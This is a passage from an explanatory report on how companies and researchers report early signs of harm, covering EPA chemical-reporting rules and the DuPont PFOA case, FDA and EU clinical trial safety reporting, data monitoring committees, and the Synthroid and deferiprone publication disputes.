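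A company need not report a finding if it discovers before the deadline that the finding rests on faulty data or a miscalculation. This exemption applies only if every author the company can reasonably contact acknowledges the mistake in writing and either corrects the analysis or explains why it cannot be corrected. A sponsor therefore cannot dismiss an unwelcome result as an error without the researchers' agreement. If the corrected result is still reportable, the company must report it.

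Part 159 also covers studies that stop early. The rule, reproduced in FindLaw's *Discontinued studies*, requires a company that ends a study before the planned date to tell EPA within 30 days and give the reason, if information about the study "is, or would have been" reportable.

This rule would cover a sponsor that halted a pesticide study because the interim results looked bad. In the earlier example of ten studies, EPA would learn that seven had stopped and would know which ones to ask about, but it might not receive all their data. If the harm was not serious, the provisions on unfinished studies apply only once all testing is complete, and a study that stops halfway may never reach that stage.

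The rule is less certain to apply to a case like Project 259. Neither statute covers sugar sold as food, but even if Pover had been testing a pesticide, neither of his early results was clearly an adverse effect, and he never carried out the step that might have shown one. Whether information about the study "would have been" reportable depends on what that step would have shown, and the sponsor could have said that nobody knew. If the rule did apply, the sponsor would have had to give the government a reason for stopping the study, and "nil" is unlikely to have been an adequate one.

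For other chemicals, EPA's section 8(e) guidance has no equivalent rule. A company that stops a study must still report the results it already has if they are strong enough. If they are not, it can end the study without telling the agency about it.

### The audit programme of 1991 to 1996

Companies did not always comply. In February 1991 EPA announced a one-time Compliance Audit Program and invited companies to search their files for studies they should already have submitted. The agency set a penalty for each type of failure and capped the total for any one company. By 1996 it had settled with 123 participating companies.

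The settlements show that more than a few companies had failed to report, but they are a poor measure of how much important evidence industry had withheld. Once a company expected to reach the penalty ceiling, each additional study cost it nothing, so it had good reason to hand over doubtful ones too. A company that believed EPA would never find its files had less reason to settle.

EPA planned a further phase on environmental contamination but abandoned it. After companies asked what the 1978 policy required them to report, the agency reviewed the relevant passages, decided they needed clarification, and suspended them in June 1991. The replacements it drafted differed so much from the original that it agreed to apply them only to future information. Companies therefore did not have to search their old files for contamination data.

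### DuPont and PFOA

DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) to make Teflon and related products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia. In 1981 the company found PFOA in the blood of pregnant workers there, and at least one had passed the chemical to her fetus. Inside Justice's *Record EPA Penalty Calls for Action, Not Celebration* reports that EPA also accused DuPont of withholding the results of studies into possible birth defects.

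EPA alleged several failures to report between June 1981 and March 2001. It filed complaints in July and December 2004, and the parties settled in December 2005. The settlement covered eight counts, seven of which concerned section 8(e). Four of the eight relied on information that EPA obtained after starting the case.

DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million civil penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects, without admitting liability. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reported that an EPA official called the penalty by far the largest of its kind in the agency's history. A company spokesperson said that DuPont had interpreted the reporting requirements differently, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

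The blood tests showed that PFOA could reach a fetus, but not that it had injured one. A company might argue that exposure without injury does not support a conclusion of substantial risk. EPA now treats new blood data as reportable if the chemical is known to have serious toxic effects and the data show a level of exposure the agency did not know about. If DuPont was truly unsure in 1981 whether the results were reportable, it could have asked EPA or sent a voluntary notice.

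DuPont's penalty was small compared with the legal maximum, which was $25,000 a day for each violation until January 1997 and $27,500 after that. A single violation lasting from June 1981 to March 2001 could in theory have cost about $184 million. DuPont's penalty for all eight counts averages about $1,400 a day over the same period. A company that expected to pay so little, and only if EPA found out, would have had little financial reason to report.

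The delay also left other people without the information. By 2005 researchers had found PFOA in the blood of 95 percent of the Americans they had tested. EPA later relied partly on information from the case to issue orders on drinking water near the plant. The 2017 order requires treatment or replacement water for any supply in the sampling area with more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA. The same information could have prompted an investigation decades earlier, although scientists knew less about PFOA in 1981 and EPA might have done nothing.

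### What EPA does with the notices

From January 1977 to mid-December 2025, EPA received 25,222 initial notices under section 8(e), including those from the audit programme. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) gives an average of 552 a year from 2022 to 2024, up from 343 in the agency's previous estimate. Companies that test more find more to report, so the increase does not necessarily mean that chemicals have become more dangerous.

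The volume of notices from chemical makers is more manageable than that of reports from drug trials, where a broad duty to report has left reviewers with more than they can use. EPA says it screens every notice, and estimates that one experienced employee spends about seven hours on each. The total is nearly 4,000 hours a year, or the work of about two full-time staff.

So screeners read the notices, but in the first reading they do not consider what else scientists know about the chemical's toxicity or how many people come into contact with it. EPA considers those things only for the notices it selects for closer study.

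EPA uses selected notices to assess chemicals, write rules that require testing, and publish advisories about health risks. It also reports that many companies have responded to their own findings by warning workers and customers, revising labels, changing or stopping production, or starting further studies. These results are useful, but EPA gives no figures for any of them, and the companies' actions are largely self-reported. EPA also doesn't say how many findings later research confirmed or refuted.

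Without those figures, the best available test of the low trigger is its cost. EPA estimates that a company spends about 50 hours and $5,100 on each electronic notice, and that the agency spends about $900 reviewing it. If 30 percent of notices concerned real hazards, as in the earlier invented example, companies and EPA together would spend about $20,000 for each real hazard. If only 1 percent did, they would spend about $600,000. Even that could be a reasonable price for an early warning of a chemical that causes cancer, if somebody acts on it. The estimate leaves out sales that a company loses because of a mistaken warning.

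Customers can usually see a company's notice because EPA places it in ChemView, a public database, unless the company claims confidentiality. Under the Act, a company generally cannot keep health and safety studies confidential, except for details that would reveal how it makes a chemical or the proportions of a mixture. EPA regards the chemical's identity as part of the study, so the same limits on confidentiality apply to its name.

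A successful confidentiality claim can still make a public notice almost useless. If a notice describes liver tumours in rats but gives only a generic name that could fit dozens of substances, a worker cannot tell whether they are handling that chemical. Since Congress amended the Act in 2016, companies have had to justify most confidentiality claims and supply a descriptive generic name when they conceal a chemical's identity. EPA may also allow a company to conceal its own name. EPA did not say in its 2026 account how many notices include such claims, so it is hard to judge how much the public can learn from the database.

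Section 8(e) also does not require companies to test their chemicals or assess their risks, so a low threshold for reporting has no effect on studies that nobody runs. EPA says that nearly all notices come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because they can afford toxicity testing. Only about 35 companies submit notices each year, averaging 16 each. A company that submits none may have safe products or may not have tested them.

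Some of the companies that do report want EPA to make more use of their notices. In 2025 the American Chemistry Council, the industry's trade association, urged the agency to use the notices when deciding how to manage the risks of new chemicals. EPA replied that it had done such analysis in the past and planned to continue "in the near future", so it is unclear whether the work was under way at the time.

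EPA is also rewriting its guidance, which it has not updated in more than 20 years. The manufacturer 3M told the agency that parts of it were confusing or out of date. EPA plans to explain when companies should report results from newer testing methods and how much contamination makes a finding reportable. It promised a draft for public comment in 2026. In May, Bloomberg Law's *EPA to Revise Guidance on Chemical Risk Reports Companies Submit* (2026) reported that lawyers saw the revision as a chance to resolve ambiguities. Clearer rules would help companies that want to comply and make it harder for others to argue, as DuPont did, that they had read the requirements differently.

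## Since 1993: reporting suspected harm during clinical trials

In March 1993 doctors at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, began a trial of fialuridine, a drug for chronic hepatitis B, in 15 patients. Eli Lilly sponsored the trial. For eight weeks the patients' side effects were mild and the amount of virus in their blood fell sharply. Then they began to feel worse, and on June 25 one of them developed liver failure. The investigators stopped the trial the next day, but six more patients became severely ill over the following weeks. Five of the 15 died, and liver transplants probably saved two others, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995), an independent study that the government commissioned.

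Because the damage continued after patients stopped taking the drug, only an earlier warning could have saved them. Possible warning signs had appeared in previous trials, but the investigators had attributed them to other causes.

### Why the earlier signs were misread

Damaged liver cells release enzymes into the blood, so doctors usually treat a rise in these enzymes as a warning. In hepatitis B, a rise can also be a good sign, because enzymes often increase temporarily when the immune system is clearing the virus. Several patients in an earlier fialuridine trial had large rises while their virus levels fell. The investigators concluded that the treatment was working and did not class the rises as serious or unexpected adverse events.

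Three patients from that trial died within six months of taking the drug. The investigators learned of only two of the deaths and attributed them to severe underlying disease or other medicines. The Institute of Medicine thought those explanations still more plausible in hindsight.

The clearest warning came from the next trial, in which 24 people took fialuridine for 28 days. One of them, a 59-year-old man, died four months after finishing the course, with acid in his blood, an inflamed pancreas and fat in his liver cells. He had had gallbladder surgery during those four months, which made the cause of death harder to determine. The Institute of Medicine later called his death the first unequivocal one from fialuridine.

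The investigators discussed this death with the sponsor, the ethics committee and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before starting the 1993 trial, but nobody yet knew how to interpret it. The investigators also told the new participants that the drug might have caused the death, although the written consent form did not list death as a risk.

Counting deaths would not have helped much in showing whether the drug was harmful. The Institute of Medicine assumed that 2% to 4% of such hepatitis patients would die each year without the drug. At those rates, the chance of at least one death among 24 patients in six months is between 21% and 38%.

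In the spring of 1993, liver enzymes rose in two of the 16 healthy volunteers in Lilly's study of fialuridine. Neither had hepatitis B, so recovery from the virus could not explain the rise. Critics argued that Lilly should have stopped every fialuridine trial. The Institute of Medicine disagreed because neither volunteer had symptoms and each had received only 10 milligrams in total, whereas earlier patients had apparently tolerated 100 to more than 1,000 milligrams. But a rise at such a low dose could also have been a reason for more concern.

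In November 1993 an FDA task force recommended treating every adverse event in current and former trial patients as an effect of the drug. This approach would have correctly attributed the 59-year-old's death to the drug, but it would also have blamed a closely related drug for three deaths in an earlier trial that the Institute of Medicine said were clearly due to HIV. The Institute objected strongly to the approach and warned that it could lead companies to abandon useful medicines.

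Officials also disagreed about whether anyone was at fault. BioCentury's *NIH's like-it-or-not views on FIAU* (1994) reported that an NIH panel called the deaths "an unavoidable accident". The FDA, however, had warned the investigators and companies that they had violated reporting requirements. The Institute of Medicine found no negligence but recommended independent safety monitoring, especially in trials where doctors could mistake a side effect for the disease or for a response to treatment.

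### The US rule: from investigator to sponsor to regulator

The main US rule on reporting harm during drug trials is 21 CFR 312.32. It covers drugs tested under an investigational new drug application (IND), the filing that allows a sponsor to give an unapproved drug to people. The FDA issued the current version in 2010.

Reporting begins with the investigator, the doctor who runs the trial at a particular site. Under 21 CFR 312.64, quoted in the CRC Toolkit, a guide for research coordinators, the investigator must tell the sponsor "immediately" about any serious adverse event, even if the investigator thinks the drug did not cause it. The investigator must also say whether there is a reasonable possibility that it did.

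The sponsor then decides whether to tell the FDA. Under the definitions in eCFR's *IND safety reporting*, it must report an event that meets all of these conditions:

- **Serious.** The event caused death, an immediate risk of death, a hospital stay, lasting incapacity or a birth defect. An event that could lead to one of these without treatment may also be serious.
- **Unexpected.** The investigator brochure, the sponsor's summary of the drug's known risks, does not list the event, or lists only a milder or less specific form. If the brochure mentions hepatitis, the death of liver tissue is still unexpected.
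- **Suspected.** There is a "reasonable possibility" that the drug caused the event, which the rule defines as "evidence to suggest a causal relationship".

One case can be enough evidence if drugs are well known to cause the condition, as with liver injury. One or more cases can also be enough if the event is rare among people like those in the trial. For common events, such as heart attacks in older patients, the sponsor needs to show a higher rate in people taking the drug than in a comparison group.

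The sponsor should consider the investigator's opinion but makes the final decision on whether its drug is a plausible cause of the harm, according to On Biostatistics' *FDA guidance "Sponsor Responsibilities"* (2025), a blog post comparing the old and new FDA guidance. The sponsor has a financial interest in that decision.

If the event qualifies, the sponsor must notify the FDA and every investigator to whom it supplies the drug within 15 calendar days of determining that the information is reportable. For an unexpected reaction that is fatal or life-threatening, the sponsor has 7 calendar days after first receiving the information.

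The 15-day deadline starts when the sponsor decides that an injury is reportable. A sponsor that takes two months to decide this about a non-fatal liver injury can still meet the deadline, although it may have broken a separate duty to review safety information promptly. Chemical makers have less room to delay because their 30 days begin when they obtain the information.

The 15-day deadline also applies to findings from outside the trial. The sponsor must report any animal or laboratory result that suggests a significant risk to people taking the drug, even if someone else did the research. Such results include evidence of cancer, birth defects, genetic damage, and serious organ damage at doses close to what people will receive. These findings would ordinarily lead the sponsor to change the trial or its consent form.

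This trigger is higher than the one for chemicals. A drug sponsor has to judge the risk to people before deciding whether to report an animal result, whereas EPA does not let a company withhold one because it doubts that the result applies to people. The FDA also requires sponsors to report a clinically important increase in the rate of a serious reaction, even if the brochure already lists that reaction.

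A report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the sponsor may deny that it did. This reduces the legal risk to the sponsor of reporting early.

If the present rule had existed in 1993, the investigators would have had to tell the sponsor about every death they knew of, whatever they thought the cause was. They might still not have reported the enzyme rises, because a change in a blood test without symptoms is not necessarily serious. They also could not have reported the death they never heard about.

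### The European rule

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation (Regulation 536/2014) has almost the same structure. Investigators must normally tell the sponsor about a serious adverse event within 24 hours. The sponsor must report unexpected serious reactions to a European database within 15 days, or within 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening.

Both European deadlines start when the sponsor becomes aware of the reaction. A European sponsor may not overrule an investigator who suspects the drug caused it. If the two disagree, the report must include both opinions. A doubtful case that an American sponsor could decide not to report to the FDA may therefore be reportable in Europe. A company running one trial in both places may find it simplest to report the case to both regulators.

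### Too many reports

A safety report is useful only if someone can pick it out from the others. From 2006 to 2014, the FDA's office for cancer and blood drugs received an average of 17,686 expedited reports (those subject to the 7-day or 15-day deadline) a year, or about 70 every working day. If each took seven hours, as a chemical notice does at EPA, the office would need about 60 full-time staff just to read them.

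The 2010 rule was partly meant to reduce the number of reports. CTTI's *Safety Reporting Meeting Summary* (2021) explains that the FDA told sponsors not to send expedited reports of individual cases when there was little reason to believe the drug was responsible. This was nearly the opposite of the task force's worst-case approach.

FDA officials led by Jonathan Jarow and Sean Khozin later checked whether the reports had improved. They reviewed a random sample of 160 expedited reports from 2015 for *The Majority of Expedited Investigational New Drug Safety Reports Are Uninformative* (2016). They judged that 86 percent were uninformative or did not meet the criteria, according to Mezher's *Drug Safety Reports Still Uninformative, FDA Officials Say* (2016). More than half described events already listed in the sponsor's own documents.

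Only 38 of the 160 reports met all three criteria, and 16 of those described events that doctors would anticipate in such patients, leaving 22, or 14 percent. The number of reports had risen slightly after 2010 instead of falling. Pink Sheet's *Industry Needs To Submit Fewer Safety Reports, US FDA Official Says* reports Jarow's complaint that sponsors "pull the fire alarm" too often.

About six of every seven reports in the sample gave their readers little or nothing to act on. The sample was small, so the true share of informative reports could have been anywhere from about 9 to 20 percent. Cancer patients also suffer many serious events because of their disease, so reports from trials in healthier people may be more useful. An informative report may give good reason to suspect the drug, but the suspicion can still be wrong.

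The surplus also affects investigators, who receive the same reports. If a sponsor sends ten reports a month to each of forty hospitals, doctors receive 400 copies a month, and at the rate Jarow found, fewer than 60 of them are informative. A doctor who has read dozens of uninformative reports may not look closely at an informative one.

Jarow and colleagues attributed the problem to differences between national rules, fear of legal liability, and uncertainty about when a pattern across many patients must be reported. The sponsor's incentives here are the opposite of those in the earlier invented example, where the sponsor bore the whole cost of a mistaken notice and reported too little. A confidential report about one patient costs a drug company very little, and other people have to read it, while failing to send one could be expensive if the patient's family sues.

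### From single cases to pooled analysis

The alternative to sending every case is to compare the number of cases in each group. Suppose 1,000 older patients in a trial take a new drug and another 1,000 take a placebo, and 36 people in the drug group have heart attacks, compared with 20 in the placebo group. A doctor cannot tell whether the drug caused any particular heart attack, but the difference between the totals is informative. If the drug had no effect, 36 or more of the 56 heart attacks would occur in the drug group in only about 2 percent of such trials.

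That is good evidence if the sponsor was looking only at heart attacks. If it counted 20 unrelated kinds of event, a harmless drug would still have about a 36 percent chance of producing at least one difference this unlikely. Pooled analysis therefore also produces false alarms, so a sponsor should decide beforehand which events it will count and how large a difference it will report.

The FDA proposed detailed advice on pooled analysis in 2015 and combined it with its general advice on reporting in a 2021 draft. In December 2025 it published the final version, *Sponsor Responsibilities*, and withdrew the guidance it had used since 2012. The new document and a companion for investigators are the guidance for 2026.

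On Biostatistics describes the main change as a shift from reporting individual cases to regularly analysing all patients' results together. The guidance introduces a "safety surveillance plan", which sets out who is responsible for safety, how often they review serious events, and how they carry out the pooled analysis. The blog calls the plan mandatory, but the notice announcing the guidance, FDA (2025), says the guidance is not binding and sponsors may use another approach that satisfies the rule. It is too early to know whether the number of uninformative reports will fall. The 2010 rule was also meant to reduce them, but the 2012 guidance explaining that rule did not achieve this.

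Whoever compares the groups also has to know which patients are taking the drug. In a blinded trial, patients and doctors do not know, and revealing this, called unblinding, can damage the trial. The FDA revised the final guidance to reduce the need for unblinding. Where unblinding is unavoidable, a sponsor can leave the comparison to an independent group.

### Data monitoring committees

A data monitoring committee is an independent group that sees a clinical trial's interim results while the sponsor and investigators do not. Usually only the statisticians who prepare the figures also see them. If the committee is satisfied, it recommends that the trial continue and does not reveal the results. If it finds clear harm or benefit, it recommends changing or stopping the trial.

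Keeping interim results from the sponsor prevents the selection described in the earlier example, in which a sponsor looked at the interim results of ten studies and ended the seven that looked bad. The sponsor can still end a trial to save money.

*The Adaptive designs CONSORT Extension (ACE) statement*, a reporting guideline for trials that change as results arrive, warns that leaked interim results can also affect how doctors treat patients, assess outcomes and report harm. If doctors hear that a drug may cause strokes, for example, they may order more brain scans for people who seem to be taking it. They would then find more strokes in that group even if the drug were harmless.

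Some committees refuse to show interim results even to a regulator. RECOVERY was a large British trial of treatments for patients in hospital with COVID-19. *Experiences of the Data Monitoring Committee for the RECOVERY trial* reports that the UK medicines regulator asked the committee several times either to suspend recruitment or to hand over unblinded figures on deaths. The committee maintained that it should not disclose such figures, arguing that regulators might close part of the trial too soon and that officials could judge the final results more objectively if they had not seen the interim ones.

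This is a strong claim for an independent committee to make against a public authority, and it is more persuasive when the committee has no stake in the product and can act immediately on what it sees. There is also little evidence for any particular level of secrecy. *Sharing interim trial results by the Data Safety Monitoring Board* (Borg Debono, Mbuagbaw and Thabane, 2017) reviewed 162 publications on what committees should share. About 80 percent gave only opinions, 17 percent were research guidelines and 4 percent were surveys.

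The committee's role is especially important for the outcomes that a trial is designed to measure. If a heart drug trial counts deaths, the sponsor ordinarily reports them to the FDA as the protocol describes, not within 7 or 15 days. Otherwise each death would produce a report, and somebody might have to unblind the patient. The committee may therefore be the only group able to notice that more people are dying on the drug.

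### How stopping rules limit false alarms

A committee that checks the results repeatedly is more likely to mistake a chance difference for a real one. Suppose it treats a difference as real whenever chance alone would produce one that large less than 5 percent of the time. If it checks a harmless drug five times at equal intervals, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14 percent.

A stopping rule sets a stricter standard before the trial starts. SENOMAC, a trial of less extensive surgery for breast cancer, planned an interim analysis with a significance threshold of 0.1 percent. According to *Survival and axillary recurrence following sentinel node-positive breast cancer*, the committee could recommend stopping the trial if deaths from breast cancer were significantly higher at that threshold after the less extensive surgery. Even five checks at 0.1 percent would give a false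 alarm in at most 0.5 percent of trials.

The stricter standard delays the warning when the harm is real. In the heart attack example, 36 cases in the drug group against 20 in the placebo group would not meet it; the drug group would need about 49. If the committee followed the rule mechanically, at least 13 more people in the drug group would have heart attacks before it recommended stopping.

Committees can use judgment instead of applying rules mechanically. Under the protocol for *ADEPT*, a trial of feeding premature babies, the committee was to judge whether there was "proof beyond reasonable doubt", given the trial's own results and other relevant studies. Anyone involved in the trial could also write to the committee about possible harm, so a doctor could report a suspicion without learning the interim results.

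A drug may also prevent one disease and cause another, so counting cases of one disease is not enough to judge it. The Women's Health Initiative, a large American study, tested combined hormone treatment in women after menopause. *Monitoring and reporting of the Women's Health Initiative randomized hormone therapy trials* (Anderson, Kooperberg and colleagues, 2007) describes how the study's monitors ended that trial early because they judged that the harms exceeded the benefits for preventing disease. The result contradicted a large body of earlier research, and a formal monitoring plan made it easier to defend.

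### The tamoxifen prevention trial

The Breast Cancer Prevention Trial tested whether tamoxifen, an established breast cancer treatment, could prevent the disease in women at increased risk. Neither the women nor the researchers knew who was taking tamoxifen and who was taking a placebo. On March 24, 1998, the independent committee concluded that the drug significantly reduced the incidence of breast cancer, according to testimony from HHS, the US health department. Oncology NEWS International's *Tamoxifen* reported that the reduction was 45 percent and that researchers ended the treatment phase 14 months early.

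Tamoxifen also increased the risk of blood clots and cancer of the womb lining. The committee used separate limits for individual diseases and an overall index that weighed the drug's benefits against its harms.

While the committee waited for a clear answer, the women in the trial had to make decisions without the evidence it had seen. Those taking the placebo could not know that tamoxifen looked increasingly likely to protect them, and those taking tamoxifen could not use the latest figures on clots to decide whether to continue.

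An example with an assumed number of women and an assumed cancer rate shows how much harm a delay could do. If 6,000 women are taking a placebo and 7 in every 1,000 develop breast cancer each year, 21 of them would be diagnosed in six months. If tamoxifen reduces that number by 45 percent, as in the trial, waiting for one more six-monthly meeting would result in about nine diagnoses that the drug could have prevented or delayed.

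Releasing the results sooner would also have risked losing evidence about long-term effects. Once women know what they are taking, those on the placebo can switch to the drug, which leaves researchers without the comparison they need. In this trial, longer follow-up found benefits and harms similar to those first reported, so stopping early seems to have done little damage to the evidence, though the committee could not have known that in advance.

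Women in a monitored trial can be told beforehand that a committee will hold back interim results, and why. Secrecy in an earlier tamoxifen trial, B-14, was less orderly. The Cancer Letter obtained a memorandum from Zeneca, the drug's manufacturer, about Bernard Fisher's reluctance to circulate certain information. Fisher, a former chairman of the group that ran both trials, feared that it might reach the press before he could present it in a paper, "in its proper context".

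A confidential report could have warned the FDA without that risk. The holder of the trial's IND had the duty to send one. B-14 began in 1982, but Zeneca's memos indicate that the company did not realise until 1993 that it was the holder.

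## 1990 to 2016: who may publish a sponsored study

A sponsor that reports a finding to the FDA on time may still be able to prevent its publication, because the right to publish depends on the research contract. Two disputes over such contracts became public in the 1990s. Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist in San Francisco, had signed a clause that let a drug company veto her paper. Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist in Toronto, came to believe that her patients were at risk, but she had signed a contract that let another company keep the trial data confidential.

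### What each clause allows

Publication clauses can give a sponsor several different powers, and one contract may contain all of them.

| Clause | What the sponsor can do | Effect on an early sign of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor ownership of data | Control who sees the full results | An investigator may be unable to check whether patients at other hospitals have the same problem |
| Review period | Read and comment on a manuscript before the authors submit it | Publication waits, usually for weeks or months |
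| Deletion of confidential information | Remove trade secrets, such as how it makes the drug | Small, unless the contract counts the results as confidential |
| Consent requirement | Refuse permission to publish | The finding may never appear |
| Confidentiality after termination | Forbid disclosure for a set time after the study ends | A sponsor that can also end the study at will can respond to bad news by stopping the work and keeping the results confidential |

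A short review period is the easiest of a sponsor's powers to defend, because the sponsor may notice a mistake or need time to apply for a patent. The University of California allowed 30 days for comments and another 60 for a patent application, according to Rennie's *Thyroid Storm* (1997), an editorial in the Journal of the American Medical Association (JAMA). Review becomes editorial control if it has no time limit, or if the researchers must accept the sponsor's changes. The asbestos companies' 1936 agreement with Gardner gave them ownership of the results and required their consent to publication, so they did not need the weaker powers. AI companies and their outside evaluators are now negotiating many of the same terms.

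### Betty Dong and Synthroid

Synthroid is a brand of levothyroxine, a hormone for people whose thyroid gland produces too little. In the 1980s it dominated the American market, partly because its manufacturer claimed that rival versions were not bioequivalent, meaning they did not deliver the same amount of hormone into the blood. In 1987 the manufacturer, Flint Laboratories, asked Dong to test this claim at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). She had already published a letter reporting that hormone content varied widely between brands. According to Rennie, both sides expected Synthroid to do best.

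Dong signed the contract in May 1988. It stated that her data were confidential and "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent" from Flint. University policy forbade this restriction, but until 1993 UCSF had no general requirement for a central office to review such contracts. The ethics committee had approved the study design by February 1988, according to Public Citizen, a consumer group. If the committee looked only at the design, it could not have caught the clause.

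The study cost the company $250,000. Twenty-two women with underactive thyroids took Synthroid and three competing products in random order, staying on each product for at least six weeks. Because Dong could compare each woman's results across products, she needed fewer participants than a trial with separate groups would have needed. By the end of 1990 she had found no significant differences and concluded that all four products were bioequivalent.

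Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over Flint, spent the next four years disputing the study. It objected to the choice of patients, the laboratory tests and the statistics, although it had agreed to the methods in advance and its staff had visited about three times a year. Two university investigations found only minor problems. Dong sent the paper to JAMA in April 1994. Five reviewers examined it, and the journal scheduled publication for January 25, 1995.

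On January 13 she withdrew it. One university lawyer had told her that the clause was improper but unlikely to cause trouble. Another now advised that Boots could enforce it and that UCSF would not defend the authors if the company sued. Boots was also about to be sold, and its price depended partly on Synthroid. The German company BASF bought Boots for $1.4 billion that March and made it part of its subsidiary Knoll.

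Later that year company employees published Dong's results, without acknowledging the people who had done the study, and reached the opposite conclusion. They listed 18 "major study limitations". Their main change was to subtract each patient's baseline hormone level, so that the figures would show only what the tablets had added. Dong considered this inappropriate, partly because it made some hormone levels negative. The correction had some merit, though, since the FDA later adopted it for levothyroxine tests in healthy volunteers. Readers could not compare the two papers and judge for themselves, because the company controlled the data and had a veto over Dong's paper, which she could not publish.

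The Wall Street Journal reported the story in April 1996. In November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by promoting Synthroid with a weaker study in healthy volunteers, and noted that the company had not disclosed Dong's results. Knoll then agreed not to block her paper, and JAMA published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged.

Knoll apologised for the delay but still rejected the conclusions. Its president, Carter Eckert, said he had stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Some caution about switching brands was justified. Rennie accepted that individual patients' levels of thyrotropin, the hormone doctors use to adjust the dose, had differed between products even though the averages were similar. A specialist quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) advised patients to stay on the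 product they were already taking. But this was a reason to publish the results with a warning, because doctors could not weigh the risk without seeing them.

Dong's team estimated that cheaper products could save American patients $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times suggested the delay might have cost more than $2 billion. That figure assumes that doctors would have started switching patients as soon as the paper appeared.

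Dong had finished the study, so her finding was not preliminary, and it threatened the sponsor's sales rather than indicating injury. But because the clause covered all data from the work, it would also have applied to an early sign of liver damage.

Rennie argues that UCSF should have told the authors to publish and, if necessary, asked a judge to rule on the clause. He doubts that Boots would have sued, because of the bad publicity. He was not neutral, since he worked at UCSF and edited the journal that had lost the paper, and his prediction was never tested. But the university had told Boots in August 1994 that there was no reason to suppress the paper, and changed its position only when it faced the possible cost of a lawsuit.

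### Nancy Olivieri and deferiprone

People with thalassaemia major, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions. Iron from the transfused blood builds up and can fatally damage the heart and liver. In the early 1990s the standard drug for removing it was deferoxamine, which patients had to infuse under the skin for many hours on most nights. Deferiprone was a tablet, and Olivieri hoped it would replace the infusions.

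Nancy Olivieri tested deferiprone at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children with funding from the drug company Apotex. One trial randomly assigned patients to deferiprone or deferoxamine. Its 1993 contract let Apotex control the release of data until a year after the trial ended, which University of Toronto policy allowed. The other trial followed patients on deferiprone for several years, and its 1995 contract had no confidentiality clause. Apotex could end either trial at any time. These details come from *The Olivieri Report* (Thompson, Baird and Downie, 2001), an inquiry for the Canadian Association of University Teachers.

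During 1995 Olivieri saw signs in the long-term trial that deferiprone was losing its effect. Liver biopsies showed that iron had stayed at or fallen to acceptable levels in only a minority of patients. She gave Apotex a report in early 1996. In April the chair of the hospital's research ethics board directed her to inform the patients, the Canadian drug regulator and the other doctors involved.

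She submitted revised consent forms on May 20. Four days later Apotex ended both trials, demanded the return of the drug and warned her not to disclose anything without its written permission. In a voicemail, Michael Spino of Apotex told her she would be "subject to legal action" if she told patients that the drug was working in only a minority of them.

Apotex held that Olivieri had misread the data and that her warning would mislead patients. Spino also wrote that the company could not keep an investigator who did not believe the drug worked. Apotex had sent her report to investigators at its other sites, who said they saw no need to notify their ethics boards. An expert panel Apotex convened in July 1996 also favoured its interpretation. The company was therefore willing to let some specialists see the finding, and it told the regulator that its annual report would cover the matter.

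This support was weaker than it looked. None of the other investigators' patients had taken the drug long enough to show the problem, and two of the panel's four members later made statements that cast doubt on its conclusion. Apotex also said Gideon Koren, Olivieri's co-investigator, took its side, but he was telling Olivieri he agreed with her.

In 1998 Apotex gave regulators a different reason for ending the trials, alleging that Olivieri had seriously violated the study protocols. Thompson and colleagues took no position on whether significant violations had occurred, but they did not believe that Apotex had ended the trials because of them. The company had been negotiating to extend the randomised trial two weeks before it ended the trials, and by its own account it found most of the alleged violations afterwards.

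The legal threats were weak. Olivieri had found the problem in the long-term trial, whose contract had no confidentiality clause. A former dean of law told the inquiry that even the 1993 clause was void to the extent that it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a significant risk. But a doctor who received such a threat could not know whether a court would agree, and the hospital did not obtain a written legal opinion until October 1997.

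The Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual defence organisation for doctors, provided Olivieri with lawyers and agreed to cover her if Apotex sued. By late July 1996 she had told the patients, and on August 14 she met the regulator, despite another legal warning that day. Because Canadian officials would not promise to alert other countries where people were taking deferiprone, she presented the results at a scientific meeting in December, even though Apotex had refused its consent.

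In February 1997 Olivieri found signs in the biopsies that deferiprone might be scarring patients' livers. Some former trial participants were still taking it under a Canadian programme for the emergency release of unapproved drugs. She informed these patients and the regulators, and began moving the patients back to deferoxamine. She and her colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 1998 that scarring had progressed in 5 of 14 patients on deferiprone and none of 12 on deferoxamine. If the drugs were equally safe, a difference at least that large would occur by chance in about 4 percent of such comparisons. But the groups were small, and critics pointed out that hepatitis C, which many people had caught from transfusions, also scars the liver.

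### Inquiries that disagreed

The dispute became public in August 1998. The hospital appointed Arnold Naimark, a former university president, to review it. Olivieri declined to take part because she objected to how the hospital had chosen him and set up the review. His December report largely cleared the hospital and criticised her for not telling the ethics board about the liver scarring. A hospital committee then questioned whether some of her patients' biopsies had been necessary. In April 2000 the hospital announced it was referring her to the provincial body that disciplines doctors.

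Thompson and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in 2001. By the time Olivieri saw signs of scarring, both trials had ended, so the ethics board no longer had authority over the patients' treatment. Its new chair had wrongly believed that one trial was continuing, and Naimark had accepted her account. He had also relied on evidence from Koren, who was then sending anonymous letters attacking Olivieri and her supporters. Koren later lied about the letters until DNA evidence identified him.

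The 2001 inquiry had its own possible source of bias, because the association that commissioned it had helped fund Olivieri's legal battles. The Canadian Association of University Teachers' *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry* replies that the three members worked without pay and required safeguards for their independence. They also had two years and could read Olivieri's documents, which Naimark did not have. Their account of the ethics board's authority is convincing because the trial records show that both trials had been closed. The provincial disciplinary body also cleared Olivieri in December 2001.

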